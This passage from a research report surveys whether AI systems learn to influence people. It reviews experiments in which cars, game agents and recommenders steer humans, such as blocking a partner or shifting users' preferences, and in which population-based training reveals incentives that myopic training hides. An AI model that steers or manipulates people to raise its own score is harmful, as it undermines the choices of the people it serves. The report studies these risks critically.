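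Later studies have not settled the matter. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) allowed for the time a brain takes to adapt to a new way of life. In its analysis of 128 species, a more complex mating system was associated with faster brain growth, and a diet of leaves with relatively smaller brains. Doubling group size would reduce brain size by only 2.7% over the 73-million-year history of the primate tree, and this effect seems to come entirely from lemurs and their close relatives.

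Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, suggest that researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Across 44 published analyses, social behaviour tended to go with the absolute size of the brain and the neocortex, while diet went with brain size relative to the body. Shultz and Dunbar also think the diet data used by DeCasien and colleagues are unreliable. Dunbar developed the social brain hypothesis and is its leading advocate, so he is defending his own idea, but the distinction between the measures is reasonable.

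Brain size is an indirect measure of how well an animal understands others. MacLean, Sandel and colleagues (2013), in *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs*, tested this ability directly in 96 lemurs from six species. Species that live in larger groups did better on a social task but not on a nonsocial one. This fits the idea that animals develop social skill where it is useful, although six species is a small sample. The evidence from other animals is also mixed. *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supports the social brain hypothesis within one species of fish, while *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* favours ecology as the explanation for brain size in octopuses, squid and their relatives.

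Even a perfect correlation between sociality and brain size would not show that animals use the extra capacity to influence others rather than to avoid them, learn from them or keep up with the group. Shultz and Dunbar's finding that deception, coalition-building, tool use, innovation and social learning tend to occur in the same primates is more relevant to machines. They take this as a sign of a flexible general intelligence. If they are right, an animal does not need a specialised social brain to deceive others, and a machine trained mainly to solve technical problems might also acquire some skill at deception.

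### Making people easier to understand

Humans shape one another's minds more than other animals do. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*, in contrast to mind-reading. In *Mindshaping* (2013), Tadeusz Zawidzki argues that people understand each other as well as they do because imitation, teaching and the enforcement of norms have already made their minds similar. They can then anticipate each other without a deep theory of each other's psychology, as drivers can when they all keep to the same side of the road.

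The philosopher Victoria McGeer thinks that everyday talk of beliefs and intentions regulates people as well as describing them, because we shape ourselves to fit the descriptions that others rely on. If I say I intend to come to dinner, you can predict that I'll come, partly because I now feel obliged to and you will reproach me if I don't.

Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021), in *The sense of should*, try to explain this kind of conformity from prediction error. They begin with energy. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and processing unexpected information is expensive, so an unpredictable social world is costly to live in. Their model has two people, Amelia and Bob. If Amelia does something that Bob did not expect, Bob learns from it and may change his behaviour, and Amelia's own predictions about Bob then become less accurate. On average,

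Amelia's prediction error about Bob ∝ |Amelia's behaviour − Bob's prediction of it|

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Amelia can therefore keep Bob predictable by doing what he expects. Theriault and colleagues describe this as a form of control without coercion, because Bob remains free to do as he likes but has less reason to change. They think that people experience it as a feeling that they *should* meet others' expectations, even when nobody would punish them for failing to.

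This kind of influence is unusual because Amelia changes her own behaviour to stabilise Bob's. Bob has the same reason to be predictable to Amelia, and both benefit. The scheduling assistant could similarly always write at nine o'clock, so that people form a routine around it and it can predict when they will reply. Much of the influence that a predictive mind has reason to exert may be mutual and useful in this way.

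Theriault and colleagues point out that once Amelia has made her surroundings predictable, she can use this to build alliances or to pick the best moment to betray someone. She may also have reason to disrupt that predictability. She can't observe Bob's expectations directly, but she can guess at them, act, and see whether he reacts unexpectedly, much as a scientist tests a hypothesis. Conforming too much can also let others take advantage of her and leave her other needs unmet.

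Tummolini and Pezzulo (2021), in *The epistemic value of conformity*, call the motive to conform intrinsically fragile. In their model, Amelia needs to conform only if she can't foresee how Bob will react when she doesn't. As she gets better at predicting him, she can break his expectations without being surprised by his reaction, so this motive would give a very good predictor of people little reason to behave as they expect.

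The model is also hard to apply to machines. It assumes that the brain uses more energy when unexpected information arrives. A standard language model's prediction errors determine how its weights change during training, but once trained, it does about the same amount of computation to read an unexpected word as an expected one.

### Language models that perceive their own effects

Language models also resemble predictive minds in that developers first train them to predict text. Many researchers have described such models as simulators, which imitate the processes that produce text without acting on the world. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) argues that they do act on the world. A model's outputs end up on web pages, people carry out the plans it suggests, and students learn concepts in the words it uses. Later models train on text that these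 outputs have helped to change.

Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that language models mostly lack perception of their own effects. An animal sees the result of a movement at once, while a model learns about the results of its outputs only when developers train its successor on newer text. If this feedback became faster and richer, they argue, training would reduce prediction error in both of the ways that active inference describes. It would adjust the model's predictions to fit the world, and it would also favour any computations that had changed the world to fit the predictions.

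In the paper's example, a language model finds a good way to explain a mathematical formula. Many people learn the explanation by talking with the model, then repeat it in papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on that text, producing the same explanation helps the model predict the text, so training reinforces the explanation.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023), a companion paper, lists three ways to close the loop, from loosest to tightest. Developers can train new models on web text that includes earlier models' outputs, fine-tune a model on its own conversations with users, or update it continuously from users' responses. Kulveit and colleagues expect developers to tighten the loop for commercial reasons, because a model that adapts quickly is more useful. The resulting influence on the world would not depend on profit, and would also occur in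 a model that a university ran for free.

Both papers predict that tighter feedback would make models more aware of themselves. Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model to a person watching dozens of security-camera feeds without knowing which one shows them. The person could look for someone with the right hair colour, but waving a hand and seeing who waves would be quicker. Similarly, a model might learn to recognise its own influence by seeing what follows from its outputs.

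Neither paper reports an experiment, and Kulveit and Hadshar label their predictions speculative. How far the predictions apply to the agents of 2026 depends on which feedback loop we mean. Within a task, agents now see the effects of their actions all the time. A coding agent runs a program and reads the error message, and an assistant can read a person's reply before writing again. But the network's weights normally stay fixed during the task, so a reply that matches the agent's prediction doesn't strengthen the behaviour that produced the reply.

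Reinforcement learning does feed the results of actions back into the weights, but it strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and a surprising result can earn as much as a predictable one. The loop that Kulveit and Hadshar describe does operate between one model and the next, through web text and stored conversations. It is slow because developers still mostly train a model, release it and then train a successor, instead of updating it continuously from users' replies.

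A simple example shows what the slow loop could do. Suppose an idea has two equally good names, and people use each about half the time. A language model writes a fifth of all new text and always uses whichever name is more common. People and the next model then learn from the combined text. If *h* is the share of text that uses the more common name, the share in the next round is 0.8*h* + 0.2. Starting from 0.50, it rises to 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74, and after ten rounds it reaches about 0.95. If the model instead used the two names in the same proportions as the text it learned from, the share would stay at one half.

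As with the retrained bank forecaster, people become more uniform and easier to predict, though no part of the process aims at this. Kulveit and Hadshar stress that their argument doesn't require the model to have intentions or instrumental goals. It is therefore a good reason to expect language models to influence people, but not to expect them to have an instrumental reason to do so. For models to have such a reason, something more would be needed, such as developers keeping whichever model best predicted the text written after its release.

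### Does reducing uncertainty mean seeking control?

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the stronger claim that an ideal agent would seek control over its surroundings, even without immediate reward, to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open. The paper adds that this would apply to an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity. If this is right, agents would have a very general reason to gain influence over people.

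Their measure of control is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. For a sequence of actions *z* and the state *s* that results from it,

empowerment = max I(*z*; *s*)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits the actions provide about the resulting state, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. An agent has zero empowerment if all its actions lead to the same state, and two bits if it can reliably bring about any of four different states.

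The same measure applies to influence over a person. Suppose the assistant can recommend either of two meeting times. If the person always takes the advice, the assistant has one bit of empowerment over the choice. It has 0.53 bits if they take the advice 90% of the time, and zero if they ignore it. It also has 0.53 bits if they do the opposite 90% of the time, because it can usually get one time chosen by recommending the other. Empowerment therefore measures how reliably the advice affects the choice, whether or not the person follows it.

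Hayashi and Takahashi start from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly, which no computer could run. Much like the agents Meulemans and colleagues describe, a variant called Self-AIXI predicts its own later actions instead of planning every step. Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to Self-AIXI's rule for choosing actions. The term depends on the difference between the agent's current policy and the optimal one, and has an adjustable weight λ. When λ is zero, the rule is the same as in the original Self-AIXI.

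They then show that a similar difference, which we can call D, appears in a standard approximation to empowerment:

variational empowerment = I(*z*; *s*) − D

As the agent learns, its policy approaches the optimal one and D falls to zero. Variational empowerment therefore rises, and Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the ideal agent maximises empowerment.

The conclusion doesn't follow. When D reaches zero, the approximation equals I(*z*; *s*), which may be large or small. For example, an agent might have to choose between two rooms. One gives a reward of 1 and leaves it no control over anything. The other gives 0.9 and lets it bring about any of four states. An agent that maximises reward enters the first room and stays there. It can learn the optimal policy perfectly, so that D is zero, and still have no empowerment. The mathematics shows that the agent's estimate becomes accurate, not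 that the agent moves to places where it has more control.

The derivation also uses the agent's optimal policy where the definition of empowerment requires the most informative way of choosing actions. In a predictable world, if an agent always takes the same best action, its choice carries no information, so its mutual information can be zero however many options it has. The sign of the added term is also unclear, because the paper makes λ positive in one place and negative in another, which reverses which actions the term favours.

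So the paper reinterprets a term that its authors added, and does not derive control-seeking from the reduction of uncertainty. Its illustration also assumes the preference it is meant to explain. An agent chooses between a region with many options and one with few, both with the same short-term reward, and the paper correctly says that an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the first. A reward-maximising agent might also choose the region with more options if those options were likely to be useful later, which is the familiar instrumental argument.

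The paper does correctly identify a risk in some designs. Engineers sometimes give agents a bonus for empowerment to encourage exploration when rewards are rare. An agent with such a bonus would have a direct reason to keep people responsive to it, whatever its task.

### Agents rewarded for influence

*Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), from Google DeepMind, bears on whether curiosity alone is enough. It simulates two agents on a circular track, following a set-up that psychologists have used with people. At each step an agent can move left, move right or stay still. It feels a buzz when it meets the other agent, a fixed object that only it can feel, or the other agent's "shadow", which follows that agent at a fixed distance. When the two agents meet, both feel a buzz, but when one crosses the other's shadow, only the one crossing feels it. The buzz feels the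 same whatever causes it, so an agent can identify its partner only by how the partner responds. Pairs of people in this situation spend most of their time interacting with each other.

Fernando and colleagues first gave the agents a reward for curiosity. Each agent had a small network that predicted whether the next step would bring a buzz, and the agent earned the most reward when a confident prediction turned out to be wrong. Over five training runs, the agents developed no lasting preference for each other over the shadows and the fixed objects. Fernando and colleagues explain that an agent can always find a way to interact with an object that its limited predictor gets wrong, so it doesn't need another agent to surprise it.

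Other rewards did bring the agents together. One was for imitating a partner and being imitated by it. Another was for "influence" and "impressionability", measured as recent growth in the mutual information between what one agent did and what the other did next. With either reward, the agents met each other far more often than anything else. This was still true when the researchers rewarded influence but not impressionability.

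The result is evidence against the idea that curiosity alone makes agents want to influence others, but it covers only one formula for curiosity in a very simple world. Rewarding agents for confident mistakes might also favour different behaviour from rewarding them for reducing uncertainty. The agents that sought influence did so because the researchers rewarded them for it, using a quantity closely related to empowerment.

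In another test, one agent received a private signal indicating one half of the track and earned points when its partner stayed there. The partner earned nothing for being there, and it did not cooperate without the social reward for influence and impressionability. When both agents also had that reward, the informed agent learned to lead its partner to the correct half by interacting with it there. This worked less well if the partner was not rewarded for being impressionable.

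Here the points the informed agent earned gave it an instrumental reason to influence its partner, and it could do so through the partner's own social reward. Fernando and colleagues suspect that people are born with a similar drive to understand and be understood. If so, an agent that needs something from a person can reward them for cooperating just by being responsive.

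## What have experiments with no commercial aim found?

Whether a system learns to use influence that would improve its score depends on how developers train it. Krueger and colleagues published the first experimental method for testing which incentives a learning algorithm reveals. They built very simple tasks, with no commercial element, in which a learner can do better by changing what it will face next.

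*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. If a crash predictor warns drivers and they avoid crashes, it has changed its own data. That change is welcome, so the term doesn't imply harm. Snow also changes the data for a predictor trained on summer roads, but that shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor didn't cause the snow.

### A bad forecast as an investment

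In the first task, a system forecasts two numbers in every round, and its penalty is the squared error of each forecast. The second number varies at random around zero, with a variance of 1. The first also varies around zero, but it is exactly zero if the system's last forecast for the second was above 0.5.

An honest system forecasts zero for both. Forecasting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected penalty, but it makes the first number perfectly predictable in the next round. If the first number would otherwise have a variance of 1, this reduces the next round's expected penalty by 1. A system that considers only the current round has no reason to do this.

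Ordinary training, which adjusts the forecasts after each round to reduce that round's error, kept them close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method engineers use to tune machine-learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly changes settings such as how fast each one learns. With this addition, learners in large populations often made forecasts above 0.5.

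The performance measure was the same as before, and no individual learner looked ahead. The outer loop scored each learner on its error in the last round of the interval. A learner that had been making the bad forecast had an easier first number to predict in that round, so it scored better and the outer loop copied it.

### Playing against one's past self

In the second task, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward in each case.

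| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last round | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should defect. They counted cooperation as a failure because a learner that cooperates is improving its own future situation, which myopic training should prevent.

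Without an outer loop, the learners almost always defected. Under population-based training they often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying. One reason is that an outer loop can reward results over a longer period than the learners consider. That can't be the only reason, because some learners also cooperated when the outer loop compared them after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that training also picks up a correlation between cooperation and good rewards, because a learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating in the previous round too.

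To isolate this effect, they used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps an average reward for each action, with no outer loop. If each action had followed cooperation and defection equally often, the averages would have been 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the learner mostly repeated its last move, so its rewards were mostly 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

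This result is fragile because it depends on an artificial start. Across 30 runs, ten learners kept cooperating, and only when they began with one made-up memory of defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without that start, the learners always defected. The experiment proves that a myopic method can produce the behaviour, but not how often it will. The learner's action coincides with good circumstances, much as it does for the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, but the learner doesn't plan and has no model of itself or anyone else.

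Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the task. When one learner makes the next round easier, a different learner benefits, so the first gains no advantage over its rivals. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tasks, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, which still cooperated as much as 20% of the time.

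These tests suggest a weakness in proposals such as MONA, which try to make agents safe through myopic training. If developers then choose between the trained agents by their long-term results, that selection could reveal the incentive the training had hidden.

### A news feed graded on accuracy

Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each round, a user arrives, the recommender picks the article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic in the top position always increases that type of user's interest in it. Users are also more likely to return if the top article interests them. The researchers trained the recommender to predict clicks and selected only for accuracy.

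The experiment included 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. With this training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred rounds, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect what they predict, gives these two changes separate names. In a *concept shift*, the relationship between people's characteristics and their behaviour changes, as when the same users come to like different articles. In a *covariate shift*, only the mix of people changes. An accuracy score does not distinguish between them.

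The extra shift appeared only among recommenders more than about 60% accurate. Below that level, those that used population-based training caused less shift than the others. A developer who tested only weak recommenders might therefore have concluded that this kind of selection protects users.

Context swapping did not work here. The recommenders' influence makes the audiences drift apart, so what suits one audience may not suit the next. Swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training, and it mainly made learning harder without such training.

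Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "extremely crude". They built both kinds of change into it, so it shows only that selection for accuracy can increase them. The increase also requires a fairly even mix of users at the start and an audience whose membership changes faster than its tastes.

### Influence that designers reward

Researchers have used cars, robots and games to study how agents influence others who respond to them. In some studies, designers reward the agent for the influence itself. Studies in which influence is only a means to a reward for something else are a better test of whether agents influence others for instrumental reasons.

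Autonomous cars have traditionally predicted where other cars will go and kept out of their way. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave the car a model of how a human driver would respond to it. They recorded people driving in a simulator and inferred the reward function that best explained how they drove. For each plan, the car computes the driver's best response and evaluates the plan given that response.

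Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, sets out the mathematics. Let *c* be the car's planned movements, *h* the driver's movements, *h*\* the driver's predicted best response, and R the car's reward. The effect on R of a small change of plan is

(∂R/∂*h*) × (∂*h*\*/∂*c*) + ∂R/∂*c*

The last term is what the car gains if the driver carries on as before. The product in front of it is what the car gains by influencing the driver, which depends on how much the driver's movements affect its gain and how far the car can change them. This product is a numerical counterpart of the path through a person in a causal influence diagram. A car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle leaves the product out of its calculation.

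Ten licensed drivers tried this system in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car was rewarded only for its own driving, such as keeping up speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, Sadigh and colleagues also rewarded it for having a particular effect on the human driver.

| Effect the designers rewarded | What the car did | Result |
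|---|---|---|
| The person slows down | Merged in front of them | Lower speeds, F(1, 160) = 228.54 |
| The person moves left or right | Occupied two lanes | Movement in the chosen direction, F(2, 227) = 55.58 |
| The person crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More people went first, χ²(1, 129) = 106.41 |

All three results would be very unlikely if the car had no effect (*p* < 0.0001), but the p-values don't measure how large the effects were. The results also don't show that a car would influence people to achieve some other goal, because its reward depended directly on what the person did.

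Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for any influence on one another, whatever its direction. They used two games with a limited supply of apples, in which each agent is tempted to act selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. An agent's reward for influence was

Σ D( *p*(other's action | my action) ‖ *p*(other's action) )

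Here D measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the sum runs over the other agents. Suppose another agent turns left half the time on average, but 90% of the time after a certain move by the first agent. The first agent gets a reward of 0.53 bits for that move and none for a move that leaves the probability at one half. Averaged over many moves, the reward equals the mutual information between the agents' actions, so it is a social form of empowerment.

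Groups with this reward collected more apples in both games, and in one of them agents without it barely learned to play. In one recorded game, the influential agent moved only when it was going after an apple. It influenced another agent by giving it useful information, since its movement showed that there was an apple beyond that agent's field of view.

Jaques and colleagues warn that agents could also influence others in uncooperative ways. They think this is less likely when agents influence each other only through messages, because a listener trained on its own reward can learn to ignore messages that don't help it. Like the limit on animal signals, this limit holds only on average, so a listener that has learned that messages are usually useful may still follow an occasional false one.

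In another experiment, each agent trained a network to predict what the others would do, then used the network to estimate how they would have acted if the agent had behaved differently. Because the agents were rewarded for influence, they had a use for models of one another.

### Influence as a means to something else

Sadigh and colleagues also gave the car the ordinary goal of reaching its destination as quickly as possible. With a simulated driver in the next lane, the car merged ahead because it predicted that the driver would brake. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merging behind instead. The car was not rewarded for the braking itself, so its reason for influencing the driver was instrumental. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that taking the driver's response into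 account was more efficient than treating the driver as an obstacle to avoid.

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) applies the idea to traffic as a whole and notes that a car that optimises its own reward "can implicitly *manipulate*" a human driver. The paper uses "manipulate" more broadly than this report does. A car that merges in plain sight deceives no one, though it does pressure a driver who wants to avoid a crash. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) reports that cars that plan this way were becoming more aggressive and proposes adding courtesy to what they optimise. A later summary of Sadigh's work, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the resulting actions as more assertive but also more efficient, and in many settings safer.

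The merging car's designers programmed it to calculate how people would respond to it, but the robots in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* by Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) had to learn from experience that other agents respond to them. In one experiment, two robot arms play air hockey, with one shooting and the other defending the goal. After each shot, the shooter changes its aim to avoid the place where the defender last blocked. The defender can't see where the shooter is aiming, so it learns to predict the shooter's next strategy from their last encounter.

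The defender blocked 91% of the last 100 shots in training, compared with 44% for a standard learning method that had no representation of the shooter's strategy and 18% for random movement. The defender also earned a bonus for blocking on the left. One version maximised its reward within each encounter, and the shots it faced were spread evenly over left, middle and right. Another version maximised its total reward across encounters. It drew 41% of shots to the left, and its average reward rose from 1.00 to 1.15. No strategy could have drawn more than about half the shots to the left, because the shooter never aims at the same place twice in a row.

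Xie and colleagues gave no reward for influence, but they did choose a bonus that made some shots more valuable than others. The bonus mattered because taking account of influence made no difference to performance in their simulated driving and landing tasks, where every strategy of the other agent was equally useful to the learner once the learner had adapted. The well-informed scheduling assistant was in the same position when morning and evening readers were equally responsive.

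Another of their tasks shows how an agent can exploit its partner's rule. The agent has to reach a hidden target on a circle. The target moves one way if the agent finished its last attempt inside the circle and the other way if it finished outside. A version of the agent that considers only the current attempt follows the target accurately. The full version deliberately overshoots or undershoots to keep the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point, so the agent travels less.

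### Influence learned from people who were not trying it

An agent may learn to influence people even when nobody in its training data does so successfully. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recordings of pairs of people playing a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Players put three tomatoes or onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. The agents could not experiment on people or practise in a simulator while learning.

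Hong and colleagues then changed the rewards so that the agent needed its partner to behave differently. In one task, a soup was worth double if the human partner delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near its partner, who dropped an onion and plated the soup instead. No recording contained this whole sequence, but some showed players putting down a plate they had picked up by mistake, and others showed players picking up a nearby plate. The learning method combined the two behaviors because together they led to a higher reward.

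Ten people played with the finished agents. The trained agent earned more than agents that imitated all the recordings or only the best ones, and more than an agent trained with artificial partners. Rewarding the agent for its human partner's deliveries is close to rewarding influence directly, because the bonus depends on what that person does.

Another experiment gives clearer evidence of an agent influencing its partner as a means to an end. A soup made only of tomatoes was worth double, whoever prepared it. The agent inferred its partner's goal from their recent moves. If the partner was heading for the onions, the agent stood in the way. Once the partner switched to tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work. However, the training data was more likely to include deliberate influence than in the previous experiment, because one player in each recorded pair knew about the bonus and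 had a reason to try to influence the other.

Hong and colleagues also paired the agents with a programmed partner that always fetched onions and could not be influenced. All the agents then scored roughly the same, so the agent that tracked its partner's intentions lost its advantage. This is good evidence that the advantage had come from influencing people. Modelling also helped the agent influence them, since it did better when it knew whom to block and when to stop.

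The partners may have played better as a result, but only as measured by the agent's reward. Hong and colleagues call influence "a double-edged sword", because an agent that had the wrong objective or misunderstood the situation would steer people towards worse choices. Training on users' feedback raises a similar problem for chatbots.

### Shaping how an opponent learns

An agent can also influence what others learn from dealing with it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, studied this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first agent's expected reward, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the settings that determine the two agents' strategies. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ as if θ₂ were fixed. The new method, known as LOLA, instead maximises

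V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

The term Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step, and η is the size of that step. The opponent adjusts its strategy to raise its reward V₂, which depends on the first agent's strategy θ₁. The first agent can therefore choose θ₁ so that the opponent learns something useful to the first agent. For example, if the first agent punishes defection, the opponent's next step will be towards cooperation.

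In this version of the game, each player loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners mostly defected and lost an average of 1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents lost an average of 1.06. Their play was consistent with tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

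When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent lost 1.28 per round and the naive learner lost 1.54. Both lost less than the 1.99 a naive learner loses against another naive learner, so the LOLA agent's influence left both of them better off.

Like the merging car, these agents received no reward for influence itself, but their designers built the calculation of influence into the learning method and gave the agents direct access to each other's internal settings. In a harder game, two agents collect red and blue coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. Naive learners took coins of either colour, while agents with this access chose their own colour about 80% of the time. The figure fell to about 60% when agents had to infer the other's strategy from its behaviour, because they achieved less by shaping an opponent they modelled less accurately.

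LOLA also assumes that the opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes the behaviour of two LOLA agents towards each other as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several successors that try to correct LOLA's faults, including one that removes this inconsistency. In the 2026 work on in-context co-player inference, the agent simulates the coming rounds instead of calculating its opponent's next learning step.

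### Influencing people to learn about them

An agent may also act on people to find out what they are like. In another of Sadigh's studies, a self-driving car needs to know whether the driver in the next lane is paying attention. Attentive and distracted drivers may look the same while they keep going, so the car moves slightly towards the driver's lane. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up to avoid it, while a distracted one may not react.

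Sadigh's car starts with a set of probabilities *b* for the different types of driver and updates them after each reaction. It maximises

λ × [H(*b* before) − H(*b* after)] + its ordinary driving reward

H is the car's uncertainty, and λ sets how much weight the car gives to gaining information. If the car begins with even odds that the driver is attentive and ends at 90%, its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47. In simulations, the car that tested drivers judged their attentiveness more accurately in every situation than one that only watched, which sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and vice versa.

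Here the designers rewarded the car for gaining information. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulation in which a car needs information for another task, moving fast drivers into another lane. It has to find out who wants to drive fast. A driver stuck behind the car can't go faster than it, so a car that only watches concludes that the driver doesn't want to. The car therefore tests the driver first, which already involves influencing them a little. If the driver's preferred speed is above a cut-off, such as 23 metres per second, the car slows down beside a gap in the traffic until the driver changes lanes.

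### Partners who follow the script

The artificial partners in these experiments follow rules that suit the agent's method. The simulated driver works out the car's plan correctly and responds in the best way. The hockey robot always avoids the last place where its opponent blocked. An agent that succeeds with such partners has shown that it can exploit a regularity in their behavior, but real people may not behave that way.

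In Sadigh's user study, real drivers slowed down when the car merged ahead of them, but they did not match the ideal driver in the car's model. Sadigh adds that the model would not work well in adversarial situations. It also leaves out how drivers learn from past encounters. Xie and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for no apparent reason. A driver behind it slows down the first time but goes around it the next time. A method that works well in a single encounter could therefore soon stop working.

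Xie and colleagues had hoped to test people against their hockey robot that influences its opponents, but they found it too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle and failed when people shot less precisely than the robot. Instead, one expert player faced a version that adapts to its opponent without trying to influence them. This version blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for the standard method. In this small test, modelling an opponent worked with a person, but influencing a person remained untested. The pandemic had also prevented a planned study with more than ten players.

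The agents in these tasks also have few alternatives to influencing their partners. The cooking agent can only stand still, move in four directions, or pick up and put down objects. It can't tell its partner that tomatoes are worth more, so standing in front of the onions may be the closest it can get to a request. The experiment can't show whether an agent that could explain the bonus would still block the way. This matters for language-model agents because they can ask, explain or lie.

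More recent experiments have not filled these gaps. Neither the circular-track simulations by Fernando and colleagues nor the MONA experiments, both from 2025, involved a person who could notice an attempt at influence, object to it or walk away.

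## Does commerce explain the influence of recommenders and chatbots?

Outside the laboratory, most AI systems that influence people belong to companies that earn more when people use those systems more. This suggests that commercial incentives explain the influence more simply than any general reason for agents to influence people. A platform sells advertising, so its engineers train the recommender to increase clicks and viewing time. A chatbot company needs customers to renew their subscriptions, so it trains the chatbot to please them. On this view, the influence comes from the business model and would disappear without it.

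The commercial explanation is hard to dismiss because commercial aims can affect what a company measures, which version of a system it releases and what instructions it gives the finished product. Carroll and colleagues add, in their paper on manipulation, that when companies repeatedly retrain and adjust their recommenders, the process can act as an outer loop that favours strategies that raise long-term profits.

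Suppose a charity takes over a system and keeps training it in the same way, rewarding the same signal, such as clicks or users' ratings. Any influence the system learns from that signal would continue, because the learning algorithm responds to the signal and not to what anyone earns from it. Influence that depends on the company's other decisions, such as an instruction to keep customers talking, could stop at once. But a charity might have chosen a different signal in the first place, so a commercial aim can still explain why a system is trained on a harmful signal.

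### Russell's claim about predictable users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a social media recommender that maximises clicks does better by changing people's preferences, so that their clicks become easier to predict, than by simply showing them what they like. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the system has a reason to make people more extreme. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He mentions revenue, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

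A recommender that maximises clicks gains from making a reader more predictable only if the reader becomes predictably keen to click. Suppose a reader wants sport on half of days and politics on the other half, and clicks only on articles that fit the day's mood. A recommender that can't tell which mood the reader is in gets a click half the time. If the reader comes to want politics on nine days out of ten, the recommender can show politics every day and get a click 90% of the time. A reader who never clicks is perfectly predictable too, but gives the recommender no clicks. Krueger and colleagues scored their simulated recommender on accuracy, so it could also gain from predictable indifference.

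*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Russell's passage and asks whether this is already happening. The writer accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way, but thinks changing what people want is difficult. For current systems, the gain from changing people's preferences might be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from matching their existing tastes better. The writer also distinguishes changing people's preferences from giving them information. Someone who discovers a new video channel may click on its later videos very predictably, although the recommender has only told them that the channel exists. A reply notes that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, which suggests at least some planning ahead.

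### What simulated users show

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested the mechanism on simulated users. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and all the users started near 130 degrees. Users with preferences around 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy.

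The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a longer series of recommendations. They also judged each recommender's choices by the preferences users had at the start and by the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A third recommender's objective gave equal weight to engagement and to each of these two measures.

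| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

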